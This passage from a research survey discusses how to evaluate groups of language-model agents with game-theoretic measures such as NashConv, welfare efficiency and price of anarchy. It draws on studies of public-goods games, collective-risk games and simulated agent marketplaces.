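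*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which language models that infer each other's strategies will approach an equilibrium. It also warns that an agent that predicts only the next move and responds to it shouldn't be expected to find equilibria that depend on later rewards or punishments.

Even a test with fixed rules becomes out of date when a developer updates a model or a user rewrites a prompt. It also can't show whether agents would adapt if their circumstances changed. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examined adaptation in 3,950 games with five language models. Six players each start with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may wipe out everything they have kept. The researchers varied this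 risk from zero to certainty.

When six copies of a model played together, four of the five models contributed close to an equal share, 20 units per player, at every level of risk above zero. Suppose all six players contribute 2 units in every round, whatever the risk. If the risk is 90%, a player who contributed nothing would keep 4 units on average instead of 20, so NashConv is 0. If the risk is 10%, that player would keep 36 on average, a gain of 16, so NashConv is 6 × 16 = 96. The agents behave identically in both cases, so the NashConv of 0 at high risk is not evidence that they took the risk into account.

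Huynh and colleagues then put one model among five scripted partners and computed the exact best response by checking every possible sequence of ten moves. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best response happened to be an equal share. They did react to their partners. For four models, the kind of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, but risk explained at most 5%, when it would have explained half for a perfect best responder.

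Mixed groups failed in ways that groups of copies did not. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time. When one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had not contributed extra to cover the shortfall.

### Payoffs nobody has written down

A language-model agent's instructions are in ordinary language, so it may be unclear what the agent is trying to maximize, whereas poker chips and supply centres can be counted. In the same experiment, the standard prompt never stated the player's goal. With no risk of a catastrophe, contributing only loses the player money, yet copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed an average of 20.9 units each. If money is the payoff, that is also each player's best-response gain. When the prompt was reworded neutrally and said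 that only the player's own cash mattered, the average fell to 0.3.

The first prompt may have produced a badly exploitable agent, or the agent may have been pursuing some other goal. NashConv can't be used to tell which, because it takes the payoffs as an input. Asking the models doesn't settle it either, because several correctly answered which of two strategies would earn more at a given risk, then contributed the same amount regardless of the risk.

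The list of possible actions is just as uncertain. An agent in a market can send any message, and its owner can change its instructions. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) treats each player's prompt as its strategy, so in equilibrium neither player could do better by changing only its own prompt. The definition is clear, but nobody can check every prompt, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words.

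In practice, researchers have to search for a better response, as *NashPG* (2025) does in large games by training a new exploiter against the fixed policy. With language models, researchers could search over prompts, programs or whole models. As with the Diplomacy exploiters, any gain the search finds is only a lower bound on exploitability. A failed search over prompts is even weaker evidence that the agents are hard to exploit, because the researcher may also have guessed the payoffs wrongly.

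### Measuring welfare instead

The obvious alternative is to measure how well everyone does. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for groups of up to 256 agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three language models to describe a strategy and then write it as a program. Half the prompts told the model to be selfish, and the other half told it to serve the group. They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and who tended to copy the combinations that earned others more.

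Welfare efficiency is 0% at the lowest total payoff possible in a game and 100% at the highest. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the averages were:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods:** contributions double and everyone shares them | 65% | 4% |
| **Collective risk:** half the group must contribute | 57% | 23% |
| **Common pool:** overuse depletes a resource | 91% | 15% |

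Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some happened to consist entirely of cooperative agents, and other users copied these successful groups. A group of 64 is hardly ever all cooperative by chance.

NashConv would have made the collapse in the public goods game look like progress. A player in a group of 64 gets back 2/64 of each unit they contribute. If everyone contributes one unit in a single round, each player could gain 62/64 by keeping it. Summed over all 64 players, that gives a NashConv of 62. When nobody contributes, NashConv is 0, but welfare is at its minimum.

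Economists call the loss of welfare in equilibrium the price of anarchy, often expressed as the ratio of the equilibrium cost to the lowest possible cost in the same game. In the traffic game with the bridge, the average cost is lowest, at about 298, when two agents take the bridge and eight take each old route, so the ratio is 360/298, or about 1.21. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies AI agents that bid for a user's task and pay what they bid if they win. Bidders offer less than the task is worth to them, so the most suitable agent may bid too low and lose to a less suitable one. In simulated markets, the welfare lost this way was often much smaller than the theoretical bounds allow.

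Total welfare has some of NashConv's weaknesses. It adds up payoffs that may not be comparable, and it can hide one agent's heavy loss. The researcher must also decide whose welfare counts, since colluding sellers would score well on a measure that left out their customers.

### Unfamiliar partners and observed strategies

Another approach is to test agents with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 such tests. As *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains, the agents under test are familiar with the environment, but not with some or all of the other agents in it. This goes further than joint-policy correlation, which pairs agents from separate runs of the same training method.

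*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that adapted the idea to language models. Entrants wrote the code around a language model, and their agents faced situations such as haggling over a price or organizing a strike. In "resident" tests, most of the group were copies of the entrant's agent, which showed whether their cooperation survived a few outsiders. In "visitor" tests, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with other agents' habits. Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm.

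The results of these tests depend on which unfamiliar agents the designers thought to include. The contest's designers also had to decide in advance which behaviour counted as cooperative. A gap metric doesn't require that judgment and, if computed exactly, covers every strategy a single agent could switch to.

Researchers can also compute gaps in a smaller game made from observed strategies. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses records of 13 language models in economic interactions conducted in ordinary language. It builds a table of average payoffs for every pair of models and solves the game in which each side chooses a model. In equilibrium, neither side would gain by choosing another of the 13. A side might still gain by using a new model or a better prompt, so the gap in the smaller game is only a lower bound on the gap in the full game.

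Huynh and colleagues used a similar table to simulate which models people would copy. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen, which contributed least. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model was picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The groups stayed the same size here, so this is consistent with the finding that larger groups do worse. Removing one of the five models could change which model won, which is a reason for caution about any result from a short list of strategies.

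All of these methods can be applied to a complete system instead of its parts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling the agents as they will be deployed and running them together for many rounds, since some failures take time to develop. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research, adds that evaluations often show that a group of agents can fail, but not that interaction caused the failure. It suggests running the same test, where possible, on a comparable system without the interaction.

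*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that commercial sensitivities can make it hard to test how different companies' agents interact, and that current frameworks are only beginning to address multi-agent deployments. Commercial sensitivities can also make gap metrics hard to compute, because finding a best response to a competitor's agent requires access to it.

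### Why keep measuring the gaps?

Welfare measures how good an outcome is, but not whether anyone has a reason to abandon it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which 100 customer agents and 300 business agents could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. It measured consumer welfare, the value of what customers wanted and received minus what they paid. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare.

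A separate test showed that customer agents favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. The 60% figure came from GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, where the third offer won 13.3% of the time. A business could therefore gain a great deal by answering faster, without improving its product or its price.

That is a best-response gain, and the welfare figures didn't include it because the simulated businesses never learned from experience. Businesses in a real market would learn, and Bansal and colleagues expect competition to shift from quality and price to speed. A researcher who measured only welfare would have concluded that the market worked well and missed an incentive that could make it worse.

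The size of a gap can also help in designing a remedy. When all 100 agents restrain themselves, each could gain 1 by taking, so a fine above 1 makes restraint an equilibrium. In the traffic game, a toll above 110 on the bridge would keep the agents split evenly between the old routes, at a cost of 300 each instead of 360. Welfare is used to choose which outcome to protect, and the fine or toll then has to exceed the best-response gain from deviating. These calculations would not be enough if the agents could evade the charge together, or if their real payoffs differed from those in the model.
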